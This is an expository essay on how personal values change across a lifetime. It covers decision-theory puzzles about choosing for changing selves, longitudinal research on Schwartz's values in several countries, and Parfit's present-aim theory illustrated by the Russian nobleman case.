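# How a person's values change over a lifetime, and which of them should guide moral judgement and the systems that serve people

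## What a value is and the ways a value can change

A person's values are the things they treat as important, such as family, independence, religious duty, adventure or being of use to others. Values change, sometimes a little and sometimes a great deal, as people grow up, take on jobs and children, fall ill and grow old. This matters because people may have to live with choices they made when their values were different, as when someone at fifty is in a career or marriage they chose at thirty. Anyone who acts on another person's behalf, such as relatives deciding for a patient with dementia or engineers whose software learns what its users want, also has to decide which of that person's values to follow.

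Bricker (1980) points out in *Prudence* that a person's concept of the good at one time may conflict radically with their concept of it at another, which makes it hard even to define a prudent life. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew came to the subject of *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) after struggling for more than a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He had seen friends become parents and come to value time with a new child more than time with friends, and he thought the same might happen to him.

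### Values, preferences and utilities

A value is something a person treats as important in general and uses to judge many particular choices. A preference is narrower: it ranks one option over another, and it may rest on values, beliefs or passing moods. Someone who prefers the train to the plane for a trip to Rome may care about the climate, believe the train is cheaper, or have slept badly before an early flight. Much of the literature doesn't separate values from preferences. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, uses "preferences", "values", "desires" and "wants" interchangeably because his argument doesn't depend on the difference. The difference does matter for deciding which values have authority, because a preference can reverse overnight without any change in the values behind it.

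Decision theorists describe what a person values with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person values more. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so if U describes someone's values, aU + b describes them equally well for any positive a. Pettigrew compares this with temperature, where 20 is twice 10 in Celsius, but the same two temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. It therefore makes no sense to say that someone values one outcome four times as much as another, because that ratio depends on where the zero is placed. We can still say that she values it more, or that the step from one outcome to a second is twice as large as the step from the second to a third, because those relations stay the same under any such rescaling. When two utility functions describe one person's values at different ages, the functions alone don't determine whether their numbers are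 on the same scale.

### What resembles a change of value

A value change is a change in what a person treats as important for its own sake. It can lead a person to reverse a preference, but so can new information, a changed situation or a passing mood, even when their values stay the same.

New information can change what a person does without changing what they value. A man who cares about his health drinks fruit juice every morning until he reads how much sugar it contains, and then he switches to water. His old value and the new fact fully explain the switch, so it does not count as a change of value. But new information can also change values directly, so we can't identify a change of value just by asking whether the person learned something. Pettigrew describes people whose values change after a diagnosis of serious illness, perhaps from the shock, perhaps because they now see from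 the outside a society built around health. Their earlier values and the fact of the illness may not be enough to explain what they value afterwards.

A change in someone's situation can be harder to tell apart from a change in their values. A person might prefer a rollercoaster to a vintage steam train at twenty, and the train at ninety. Pettigrew sets out one natural reading, on which the person wants physical pleasure at both ages, but their body has changed, so the ride that once gave them a rush of adrenaline now brings nausea and a tight chest.

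Some economists have tried to extend this reading to nearly everything. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that people's tastes are stable, even when they become addicted. They modelled heroin as an input to an underlying commodity, euphoria, and assumed that the more euphoria a person has already consumed, the more heroin they need to produce the same amount. One can probably always find some deeper constant of this kind, but it has less content in more serious cases. Pettigrew asks what someone wants steadily throughout if they would rather not be a parent before adopting and would rather be one afterwards. The obvious candidate is "getting whatever I endorse at the time", and he grants in his earlier book that one can build a workable rule for choosing on it. But that relabels the change more than it removes it, since what the person endorses is still different.

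Passing moods can also change what a person prefers. At one o'clock, someone at work would rather spend five minutes on social media than none, and none rather than half an hour. By five past, logged on, they like the half-hour best. By 1:31 the original ranking is back. Pettigrew treats this as a short-lived change of preference, the usual structure of temptation. It is not a change of value in the sense above, because what the person thinks important about the working day need not have changed. People tend to side with the one o'clock ranking and look for ways to enforce it, such as an app that ends the session after five minutes. Pettigrew points out that they are much less ready to side with the earlier ranking when the change lasts and comes from a profound event in someone's life. The distinction is not sharp, and a low mood that lasts for years may be impossible to tell from a change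 of values, even for the person in it.

### Drift, self-change, refinement and conversion

Lasting changes differ in how quickly they happen and how much the person contributes to them. Value drift is change that the person neither chose nor noticed while it was happening. The playwright Alan Bennett, whom Pettigrew quotes, called one version of it a "dreary safari" from the left of politics to the right. Other people drift from right to left. People usually discover drift afterwards, when they read an old diary or talk to an old friend.

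In deliberate self-change, a person first picks new values and then tries to acquire them. Pettigrew imagines a man named Giang who values seriousness in all things and has no time for frivolity, but would like to care a little less about seriousness and a little more about frivolity. His friend Gail has the balance he wants, and he expects that if he spends more time with her, his preferences will move towards hers.

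In gradual refinement, a person keeps a value but changes their view of what it requires. A girl who thinks honesty means not telling lies may, over some years, come to see a misleading silence as dishonest too. One could say she came to understand better what she had valued all along, but she might instead have come to allow white lies told out of kindness. If both paths were open to her, her childhood value did not already include her adult understanding of honesty.

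Abrupt conversion is the most visible kind of change. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Blandine, wants for years to play in a band and places enormous value on the emotional side of life. Then, without choosing to change, she drops all of this and commits herself to particle physics.

Many cases that are hard for theories of choice to handle fit none of these descriptions neatly. Aneri, also Pettigrew's invention, has offers to train as a police officer and to work as a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction. She knows that people tend to take on values that suit their jobs, and that in the police she would probably come to value conformity much more. The police job would then suit her later values very slightly better than the conservation job suits her present ones. If she joins the police, she will have foreseen the change in her values without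 aiming at it. Parenthood often works the same way. The person deciding cannot claim ignorance, because they already know both their present values and the ones they would probably come to hold.

### The gap in decision theory

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, scores each act by averaging the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by how likely the person thinks it is if she performs that act. Rationality then requires an act with the highest score:

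V(act) = the sum, over all possible states of the world, of P(state, given the act) × U(act in that state)

Suppose a walker puts the chance of rain at 0.4. She rates carrying an umbrella in the rain at 6, carrying one in the dry at 5, getting wet without one at 0, and a dry walk with free hands at 8. Taking the umbrella scores 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.4, and leaving it scores 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, so she should take it. A change in either the forecast or what she cares about could reverse that answer. If a new forecast cuts the chance of rain to 0.2, leaving the umbrella scores 6.4 and taking it scores 5.2. If the forecast stays the same but she comes to care much more about having her hands free, enough to add 2 to both outcomes without the umbrella, leaving it scores 6.8 and taking it still scores 5.4.

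In the first variation P has changed, and decision theorists have well-developed rules for how beliefs should respond to evidence. In the second U has changed, and the formula doesn't specify which time's U to use. This doesn't matter if values stay the same, which decision theory assumed for most of its history, according to Strohmaier and Messerli's 2023 survey *Preference Change*. But if a person's values change, she has several utility functions over her lifetime, and the formula works equally well with any of them. She might use the one she has when she decides, the one she will have when the effects arrive, or the one she holds for longest. She might also combine them, in which case she needs weights. Pettigrew remarks that one might well think the standard theory gives no guidance on which of these options to choose.

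The philosopher Sarah Moss objected to Pettigrew that the gap is imaginary. A person's present utilities already include however much she cares now about what she will value later, so she can simply use those. Pettigrew's answer depends on what utilities are. For a constructivist about decision theory, preferences come first and the utility function is whatever set of numbers fits them, so the objection succeeds. Pettigrew is a realist, and he thinks utilities are states of mind that people consult to form preferences. He therefore separates local utilities, which record what someone values at a given time, from the decision-making utilities she should use to choose, and asks how the second should depend on the first. The problem may remain for the constructivist too. A woman who has not made up her mind about adoption is trying to work out how much her later values should count, and it doesn't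 help to tell her that her preferences will show the answer once she has them.

### Ana's choice

Ana must choose between adopting a child and staying childless. By her present values she would rather stay childless. If she adopts, her values will change and she will much prefer being a parent. If she does not, they will stay roughly where they are. The figures are utilities for each outcome as a whole, by the values of each self:

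| | Adopting | Staying childless |
|---|---|---|
| Ana now | 4 | 7 |
| Ana later, if she adopts | 9 | 2 |
| Ana later, if she stays childless | 3 | 7 |

"Self" here means only Ana at a certain time, described by the values she holds then. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual*, likewise speaks of selves for convenience, without implying anything about whether they are separate persons.

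This example is simplified. Ana is certain how her values would change, although some philosophers hold that nobody could know this about parenthood beforehand. The rise from 4 to 9 comes from a change in her values, not from learning that the nights are quieter or the costs lower than she feared. The example also leaves out the interests of the child and of anyone else, which would matter a great deal in life.

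If Ana adopts, she will rate adoption 9 and childlessness 2, and approve of her choice. If she stays childless, she will rate childlessness 7 and adoption 3, and also approve. She would be glad of either choice, so expecting to be glad can't settle which one to make. *Prudence for Changing Selves* (Bykvist, 2006) describes the reverse case, in which someone would prefer being unmarried after marrying, and being married after staying single. Pettigrew's would-be novelist Cheragh faces a similar problem. If she wrote her book, her literary standards would rise above what the book can meet, and if she didn't, she would wish she had.

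Ana's predicament also differs from the better-known conflict between youth and age. Moreno assigns numbers to an example of Thomas Nagel's, in which a young self values an adventurous life at +10 and a quiet one at −5, while the old self values them at −3 and +7. In that example, the person's values change with age, and both selves will exist. Ana has two possible later selves, and her decision determines which one will exist.

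We have assumed that all the numbers are on one common scale. If we halve the figures for the Ana who adopts, to 4.5 and 1, she still prefers adoption, but her margin falls from 7 to 3.5. This doesn't matter if we consider only which option a self ranks higher, but anyone who adds or compares amounts across selves needs the common scale and has to justify it.

Philosophers have given five main kinds of answer to a case like Ana's. The first is that she should go by the values she holds when she chooses. The second is that the values of every period of her life count, though perhaps not equally. The third is that her later values take precedence where experience has made them better informed than her present ones. The fourth is that she has true values beneath the changes and should go by those. The fifth is that new values have authority only if they came about in the right way.

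## How much people's values change from childhood to old age

How often people face a choice like Ana's depends on how much values change over a life. Psychologists study this by repeatedly asking the same people, over years or decades, what matters to them. Most of this research uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who argued that people everywhere share the same ten basic values and differ in how they rank them.

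### Schwartz's ten values

The table shortens the definitions that Nezlek (2024) gives in *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation*.

| Group | Value | What it aims at |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Between the groups above and below | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
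| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Personal success by society's standards |
| | Power | Control over people and resources |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability for society, relationships and oneself |
| | Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social norms |
| | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
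| | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |

"Conservation" here means keeping things as they are. Protecting nature falls under universalism.

Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values have compatible goals, so someone who cares about tradition usually finds it easy to care about conformity too. Values on opposite sides conflict. A person who wants both to follow social expectations and to think for herself often has to give up some of one to get the other. Openness to change therefore lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence. Researchers disagree about where hedonism belongs. Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, count it under openness to change because that fits their data better, while Nezlek notes that Schwartz and his colleagues have also scored it as self-enhancement.

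Schwartz and his colleagues measure these values with two main questionnaires. The Schwartz Value Survey lists 57 terms, such as "social order" or "creativity", and respondents rate each from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The Portrait Values Questionnaire describes imaginary people, such as someone who finds success very important, and respondents say on a six-point scale how much each person resembles them. This format is easier for children and for anyone who finds abstract terms hard to rate.

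Some people rate every value highly, so researchers often subtract each person's average rating from each of their scores. If one respondent gives security 6 and averages 5 overall, and another gives it 5 and averages 4, both get an adjusted score of +1. Adjusted scores measure how important a value is to someone compared with their other values. A value's score can therefore rise because the person has come to care less about another value.

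### Average change, rank order and generation

Values can be stable in one sense and unstable in another. Suppose four people rate security at 2, 3, 4 and 5 when they are thirty, and at 3, 4, 5 and 6 when they are fifty. The average has risen from 3.5 to 4.5, which is a mean-level change. But their order is the same, so their rank-order stability is perfect, with a correlation of 1. If they instead rate it at 3, 2, 5 and 4 when they are fifty, the average is still 3.5, but the first two people have swapped places and so have the last two, and the correlation is 0.6. Individuals can therefore change a good deal while the average stays the same. The correlation also falls when people's answers vary for reasons unrelated to their values, such as reading a question differently the second time.

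A survey taken at one time cannot separate the effects of ageing from those of belonging to a generation. If seventy-year-olds in 2010 cared less about excitement than thirty-year-olds did, they may have lost interest as they aged, or people who grew up in the 1940s and 1950s may never have cared much about it. A panel study, in which researchers question the same people repeatedly, can detect change within a person, but that change may come from ageing, from historical events during those years, or from both. Because age is the survey year minus the year of birth, researchers can separate the effects of age, generation and historical period only by making further assumptions.

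For a long time, most scholars assumed that values settle by early adulthood. The psychologist Milton Rokeach, who devised a list of values that researchers still use, thought values were largely stable after that. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued in 1977 that people form their values in their early years and mostly keep them, so a society's values change mainly because younger generations replace older ones. In *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife*, Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle (2014) call this the "age stability" hypothesis and contrast it with the "situational influence" hypothesis that new events and experiences continue to change adults' values. Few researchers had followed adults long enough to tell which hypothesis was right.

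### From the first school years to the late twenties

Children's values don't move steadily in one direction. *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom* reports four measurements from the early years of elementary school. On a scale where zero is the child's own average across values, the average score for self-enhancement fell from −0.38 to −0.79, while self-transcendence rose from 0.42 to 0.58. The decline in self-enhancement reverses a few years later. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adolescence*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues questioned 382 pupils six times over two years, starting when they were ten, and found that self-enhancement and openness to change both rose.

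How strongly people hold a value relative to their peers becomes more stable with age. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (2026), which divides Schwartz's ten values into nineteen narrower ones, found correlations over three years ranging from 0.30 for acting independently to 0.56 for following rules. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) followed 270 people in their twenties for eight years and found correlations averaging 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. The average importance of conservation, self-transcendence and power still rose in this group, while achievement fell and openness to change stayed level.

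Gvirtz and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger sample of 80,814 people aged 18 to 75. Among younger people, focus on themselves and on new experience rose with age, while among adults, concern with security rose. The participants' average age was 27.5, and they took an online quiz that matched them with *Star Wars* characters. Each person answered only once, so the results show differences between age groups, not changes in individuals.

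### The Dutch panel

The best evidence on adults comes from the LISS panel in the Netherlands, which draws its members from the population register. Since 2008, members have rated the values on Rokeach's list, which researchers then sort into Schwartz's categories. Two teams have analysed these ratings. They mostly agree about how people changed, but disagree about why older people differ from younger ones.

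Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, used only the 1,599 people who answered all seven of the surveys they selected from 2008 to 2020. The average rank-order correlation over the twelve years was 0.44, lower than in the example where everyone swapped places with a neighbour. This probably overstates how much people's values changed, because the correlation was already down to 0.53 after one year, from 2008 to 2009. People's values are unlikely to have shifted so much in a year, so most of that shortfall is probably noise in the answers. If we treat 0.53 as the correlation that perfectly stable values would produce, the twelve-year stability of the values themselves is 0.44 ÷ 0.53, or about 0.83. This rough estimate is probably somewhat high, because some people's values will have changed in the first year.

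Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The median correlation was 0.70, but for a quarter of people it was below 0.47. The youngest group, whose average age was 21 at the start, changed most. They came to care more about security, self-direction, universalism and benevolence, and less about stimulation and power. Changes were smaller in each older generation and negligible in the oldest. However, the youngest group had only 106 people, and the people who stayed in the panel for all twelve years were somewhat older and better educated than the panel as a whole.

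Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, kept people who had missed surveys, which gave them 10,860 respondents aged 25 to 70 between 2008 and 2019. These people answered about three times each on average. The yearly changes within individuals, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit for how widely people's scores spread), were small:

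| Value | Average change per year |
|---|---|
| Universalism | +0.021 |
| Hedonism | +0.008 |
| Stimulation | −0.015 |
| Achievement | −0.015 |
| Benevolence, self-direction, conformity | no significant change |

For comparison, Dutch women scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than men on universalism. The average person would take about fifteen years to change by that much at a rate of 0.021 standard deviations a year.

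The averages also combine people whose values were changing in opposite directions. Among younger adults, benevolence and conformity rose while stimulation and achievement fell. Among older adults, benevolence and conformity fell slightly, while stimulation and achievement levelled off. This doesn't fit the common belief that people become steadily more conformist as they age.

Smallenbroek and Stanciu also report that about half of the variation in their data lies within individuals, and they count this as value change. That probably overstates the change, because this half also includes noise in the answers and temporary ups and downs. Differences between people in their lasting upward or downward trends explained only about 1 to 2.5 per cent of the variation.

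Leijen and colleagues conclude that differences in values between older and younger adults are mainly generational, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu attribute most of them to age and find few generational effects. Much of this disagreement comes from how the two teams built their models. Leijen and colleagues measured a person's age relative to the average of their generation, so any difference between a typical 68-year-old and a typical 21-year-old counted as generational. Smallenbroek and Stanciu included age as a separate variable and divided people into ten birth groups instead of four. Because age and year of birth are closely tied, the same survey answers can support both conclusions.

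The two studies do agree that younger generations care more about hedonism. In a survey taken at a single time, this difference would look like people losing interest in pleasure as they age. Leijen and colleagues found no such loss within individuals, and Smallenbroek and Stanciu found a slight rise.

Some of their other disagreements may come from how they sorted Rokeach's items. Leijen and colleagues counted "freedom" as self-direction and "wisdom" as universalism, and Smallenbroek and Stanciu did the reverse. Leijen and colleagues found that self-direction rose, especially among the young, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu found no change. So if people came to care more about freedom, the first team would have recorded a rise in self-direction and the second a rise in universalism.

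### Germany and New Zealand

*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) analysed two longer German studies. One is the German Socio-Economic Panel, a representative household survey. The analysis used answers from 1990 to 2016 by people born between 1966 and 1978, which gave 19,566 observations from 7,833 people. Their average age rose from 21 to 45. The table gives the estimated averages, on a four-point scale, for people without higher education. The last column divides each change by the standard deviation in 1990.

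| Group of values | 1990 | 2016 | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 3.00 | 2.57 | −0.73 |
| Self-enhancement | 3.21 | 2.86 | −0.73 |
| Conservation | 3.11 | 3.47 | +0.56 |
| Self-transcendence | 2.60 | 2.75 | +0.31 |

People with higher education moved in the same directions. The German changes look much larger than the Dutch ones, but they cover 26 years. A fall of 0.73 standard deviations over that time is about 0.028 a year, not far above the faster Dutch rates. The German data also include the early twenties. Most of the change happened between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties.

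The rise in conservation in the German survey may reveal little about people's respect for tradition or social order. The survey did not use Schwartz's questionnaire, and its two conservation items asked how important it was to have a happy partnership and to have children. It would be unsurprising if people rated these higher at 45 than at 21. Also, only 22 per cent of the sample gave answers that spanned the whole period.

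The second German study avoids the first problem, because it used ten items modelled directly on Schwartz's values. Researchers followed 242 peace activists and sympathisers, most of them highly educated, from 1999 to 2017, as their average age rose from 28 to 46. Conservation rose in this group too, from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale, or by nearly 0.4 standard deviations. Self-transcendence rose slightly and self-enhancement fell slightly. Openness to change fell from 4.76 to 4.58 over the first ten years, then returned to 4.76, so a ten-year study would have found only the decline.

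Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for only three years. Participants' value priorities were highly stable, except that women's conservation values became less stable after fifty. Older people rated conservation higher than younger people did. But according to Smallenbroek and Stanciu, individual participants came to value conservation less over the three years, the opposite of what the difference between age groups would suggest. Leijen and colleagues, however, report that the same study found a rise in conservation.

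The European adult studies are most consistent on self-transcendence, or at least on universalism, which rose in all of them. Self-enhancement mostly fell. Power fell among the young Dutch but rose among the young adults whom Vecchione and colleagues followed. Results for openness to change are the least consistent. It stayed level in one study, fell in another, and fell then recovered in a third. In the Dutch panel, stimulation declined while self-direction held steady or rose. Gvirtz and colleagues warn that combining values into four groups can hide such differences.

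The reversal we imagined for Ana is therefore much larger than the average change. But individuals can differ widely from the average, and values change fastest in the years when people most often decide about children and careers.

### What brings the changes about

*The Dual Route to Value Change* (Bardi and Goodwin, 2011) proposes that values can change automatically or through effort. In automatic change, a person's surroundings change their values without their thinking about it. This is how value drift would happen. In effortful change, people think about their values and revise them, as when someone hears an argument for vegetarianism, can't answer it and comes to care more about animals.

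Bardi and Goodwin name five things that can trigger a change in values. One is priming, where something in the environment brings a value to mind, perhaps many times a day. Three others are adaptation to new circumstances, identification with a person or group, and direct persuasion. The fifth is consistency maintenance, where people adjust a value because it clashes with something else they believe or do. Someone who moves to a new country may experience all five within a month, so it can be hard to tell which ones changed their values.

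When one value changes, others usually change with it. The four longitudinal studies in *The structure of intraindividual value change* found that when people come to care more about one value, they also come to care slightly more about compatible ones and less about opposing ones. Smallenbroek and colleagues also found that opposing groups of values moved in opposite directions in Germany. Because they used unadjusted ratings, their result can't be a product of subtracting each person's average, a scoring method that lets one value rise only if others fall.

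A second explanation, which Smallenbroek and Stanciu draw from a theory of personality development, is that people change as they commit themselves to roles such as worker, partner or parent. People gradually come to value what helps them meet the daily demands of those roles. This would explain why change is fastest in the twenties and thirties, when many people first take on these roles. It explains less well why universalism kept rising at every age, or why conformity declined among older Dutch adults. The economy also matters, since respondents put less weight on universalism relative to their other values when unemployment was high.

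People's values can also match their roles because people choose roles that already suit them. Smallenbroek and colleagues describe a study in which Bardi and others measured the values of police trainees in England before training and nine months after it. Trainees who already held particular values strongly were more likely to develop them further. Aneri starts with only a slight leaning towards conformity, so police work might change her less than she expects.

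There is little evidence on how parenthood changes people's values, given its prominence in the philosophical debate. Leijen and colleagues suggest that becoming a parent may have caused some of the change among their youngest respondents, citing research that links the presence of children to more concern for others. Among the German activists, 81 per cent were childless in 1999 and about 37 per cent in 2017, and openness to change dipped during those years. Smallenbroek and colleagues speculate that careers and young families left people less room for it. None of the main models of the Dutch or German data compares people who became parents with people who did not.

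Two shorter studies looked at people who were raising children or had migrated. According to Smallenbroek and Stanciu, the correlation between people's values before and after an interval of one to two years averaged 0.56. That is about the same as the Dutch panel's figure for ordinary adults from one survey to the next. The comparison is loose because the questionnaires differ, but it gives no sign that these transitions commonly overturn people's rankings. The transitions could still shift everyone's values in the same direction, since a shared change wouldn't affect the correlation.

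### Whether people see the change coming

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, argue that people of all ages expect to change less than they will. For their study of values, they recruited 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 through the website of a French television programme, and 82 per cent were women. Participants rated the importance of Schwartz's ten values. Half answered as they would have done ten years earlier, and the rest answered as they thought they would in ten years' time.

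The researchers then compared people's predictions with the memories of people ten years older. For example, they compared the change thirty-year-olds predicted for the next decade with the change forty-year-olds remembered from the last one. Both groups were describing the years from thirty to forty, so the comparison allows for change slowing with age. At every age, people remembered more change than people ten years younger predicted. The regression coefficient for the gap was −0.46 overall and −0.34 among people over fifty. If those figures are on a standardised scale, as the paper's graph is, the overall gap was about nine tenths of a standard deviation, which is large.

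The older group's memories may be wrong. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, points out that the researchers never followed anyone to see how much they changed. People might exaggerate how different they used to be, perhaps because they like to think they have grown. Quoidbach and colleagues checked their personality results against a separate American panel. In that panel, the agreement between people's personality scores ten years apart was 0.52, close to the 0.51 between present and remembered scores in their own study. The agreement between present and predicted scores was 0.65, which suggests that the predictions were less accurate than the memories. But the two surveys used different personality scales, and the researchers did no such check for values.

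The second problem Jarrett raises is that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose a woman knows that her concern for security will probably move by one point in the next decade, but thinks it as likely to rise as to fall. Her best single prediction is that it will stay the same. The researchers measured the size of each change regardless of direction, so they would record her as predicting no change. To avoid this problem, they asked a further 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", without asking how. The gap appeared again, but this question was not specifically about values.

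The researchers also asked 7,130 people about things that are easier to remember, such as their favourite music and the name of their best friend. People again reported more change over the past decade than people ten years younger expected over the next one. This makes it less likely that memory is the whole explanation. However, a best friend is not a value, and friendships can end for reasons unrelated to what either person cares about.

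Later work has not settled the matter for values. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* covers the same ten values and also asks people directly how much their values have changed or will change. It still relies on memory, so Jarrett's first objection applies to it too. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* suggests that some expectations of stability are reasonable. Adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and outgoing over the past ten years but did not expect to become more so, which roughly matches how those traits develop.

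A stronger test would ask people to predict their own ratings and then question them again ten years later. People base decisions on such predictions, accurate or not. According to *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, the changes people perceive in themselves can differ a good deal from the real ones and still affect what they do. If Ana underestimates how much adopting a child would change her, she will give too little thought to the values she would have as a parent.

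## The view that present values decide

Suppose Ana does foresee how much a child would change her. She still has to decide whether the values she would have as a parent should count today. The simplest answer is that they shouldn't, except to the extent that she already cares about them.

One argument for this view is that a person can deliberate only from her present values. A woman who decides to do whatever her sixty-year-old self would thank her for is still acting on something she values now, her later contentment. This is true, but it does little to support the view, because someone who gives every period of her life equal weight is also acting on what she now thinks is the right way to choose.

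A stronger argument is that people hold their values as beliefs about what is right, not as tastes. Take a 25-year-old vegetarian who believes that killing animals for food is wrong, but expects to be eating meat happily at 50. If her vegetarianism were a taste, like a dislike of olives, she might sensibly allow for the change. But she thinks the suffering of animals is a reason not to eat them, and that it will still be a reason when she is 50. She therefore thinks her older self will be mistaken, and she has no reason to compromise with a mistake just because she will be the one making it.

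Parfit (1984) makes this argument in *Reasons and Persons* using Nagel's example of an adventurous young man who expects to value security and status in twenty years' time. Nagel thought the young man could either give his later values no weight, because he is convinced they are worthless, or treat both sets of values as mere preferences. In the second case, he would aim to live at each age however he then likes, and should take care not to close off a respectable middle age. Parfit objects that this second response requires him to give equal weight to what he believes justified and what he believes worthless, which is irrational and may not even be possible. The same holds for beliefs in general. Someone can say that a claim is true although they used to doubt it and may doubt it again, but they can't say that it is true and that they don't now believe it.

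### The present-aim theory

Parfit calls the general position the present-aim theory and distinguishes three versions. On the instrumental version, a person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil her present desires, which for Parfit include projects and other aims. The deliberative version instead uses the desires she would have at the time of acting if she knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and were free from distorting influences. Neither version rules out any desire as such, so if someone thought clearly and still preferred the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, it would be rational for him to act on that preference. Parfit therefore favours a critical version, on which some desires give no good reason to act, and others may be ones that any rational person ought to have. On this version, a person's values and moral beliefs can also give her reasons.

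The main rival is the self-interest theory, on which a person has most reason to do whatever would make her own life go best as a whole. If a good life consists in getting what one wants, she should give equal weight to what she wants at every age. Parfit thinks this position is unstable because it lets her favour herself over other people but not the present over other times. Anyone deciding what to do asks "What shall I do now?", and "now" picks out a time just as "I" picks out a person. If it can matter that a desire is mine and not yours, why can't it matter that I have it today and not in twenty years? And if it is irrational to favour one time over another, it may also be irrational to favour one person over another, which self-interest theorists deny.

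A defender of the self-interest theory can answer that every later time will become "now" for me, while other people will never become me. Parfit grants that this has some force. The comparison between "I" and "now" is therefore a reason to doubt the self-interest theory, but it doesn't prove that present values should decide.

Bricker gives the present-aim theorist some indirect support. He argues that whether a man has lived prudently depends on the man's own concept of the good, so two observers can agree that someone who pursued riches was prudent even if one of them thinks he did not have a good life. A present-aim theorist treats a person's later concept of the good much as Bricker treats the observers' standards, as irrelevant to whether the person is prudent now. But the later concept is also the person's own, and the rule that we should judge people by their own standards doesn't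 specify which of their standards to use.

The present-aim theory can give people reasons to protect their future, so it differs from living for the moment. Parfit imagines being in agony that will end for good in a minute. He can press a button to stop it instantly, but it will then return a few minutes later and last for fifty years. Someone who cared only about how he felt at that moment should press the button. On the present-aim theory, Parfit shouldn't press it if he cares now, as nearly everyone does, about what happens to him later. The critical version of the theory can require him to care equally about every part of his future, as long as it lets him care more about something else. A 25-year-old radical can therefore pay into a pension without adopting the politics she expects to have when she retires.

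### Why past desires lose their claim

The philosopher Richard Brandt gave the example of a man who, as a child, wanted to ride a roller coaster when he was fifty. Suppose he is now fifty and has no wish to ride one. Hardly anyone would think he has a reason to do so. But if desires counted equally whenever a person had them, the child's wish would still count, and it would count for a lot if it had been strong.

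The child's wish may have been conditional on its own persistence, meaning that he wanted the ride only if he still wanted it when the time came. Parfit's example is wanting to swim when the moon rises. Many desires for pleasure are like this, because getting what one used to want brings no satisfaction once the desire has gone. The boy probably assumed he would still love roller coasters. If so, the man who stays at home isn't overriding the boy's wish.

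Other desires are unconditional. Parfit imagines talking to a stranger on a train until he strongly wants her to succeed in her ambitions, though he knows the feeling won't last. He wants her to succeed whether or not he still cares. He also imagines paying for fifty years into a fund to preserve Venice. Throughout that time, his two strongest desires are that the city be saved and that he be one of its saviours, and if asked, he would have said that he wanted both even if he later stopped wanting them. Then he develops a new passion and no longer cares about Venice. If we weigh desires by their strength and duration, his fifty years of caring may outweigh everything he wants now or will want in the few years he has left, in which case he would have to go on paying.

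One might say that he can stop because he has changed his mind about how much Venice matters. Parfit answers with an example from his own life. From the age of 7 to 24 he wanted above all to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later came to prefer another career. He lost the desire, but he never came to think poetry less worthwhile. He expects most people to find it hard to believe that he still has a strong reason to write poems.

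If we can ignore a desire merely because it is past, then the timing of a desire matters, and the self-interest theorist needs a new explanation of why future desires should count as much as present ones. One obvious explanation is that nobody will be disappointed if the man of fifty skips the ride, whereas Ana's later self will be there to be glad or sorry. This gives Ana a good reason to care how she will feel, but a weaker reason to promote whatever her later self will think important. The vegetarian can hope to be happy at 50 without thinking this gives her any reason now to support the meat trade.

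### The Russian nobleman

A person with an unconditional desire may want to protect it from her later self. In Parfit's best-known example, a young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he knows his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them, asks her to revoke the document, and says he releases her from her promise.

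On the present-aim theory, the young man's precautions are rational because he wants the peasants to have the land whatever he may want later, and he regards the change he fears as a corruption. But the older man's attempt to undo the arrangement is rational too. The theory is about what each man has reason to do at the time, so the wife needs another basis for deciding whose wishes to follow. A family can be in much the same position when it holds an advance directive, which is a person's instructions about medical care for a time when they can no longer decide.

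Ordinarily, the person who receives a promise can cancel it. People make exceptions when something impairs his judgement, as when a smoker makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes and later begs for one. Nothing impairs the older Russian's judgement. Parfit compares such cases to that of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any contrary order he gives later. If the general then orders a retreat, the troops should retreat. By that comparison, the wife is free to revoke the document.

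Parfit thinks the wife can still reasonably believe that she is not released from her promise. She may feel that the young man she married no longer exists, and that her promise to him is like a promise to a dead friend to look after his children, which nobody is left to cancel. On Parfit's account of personal identity, a person can be more or less connected to his own past, so a large enough change of character can resemble a death in some respects.

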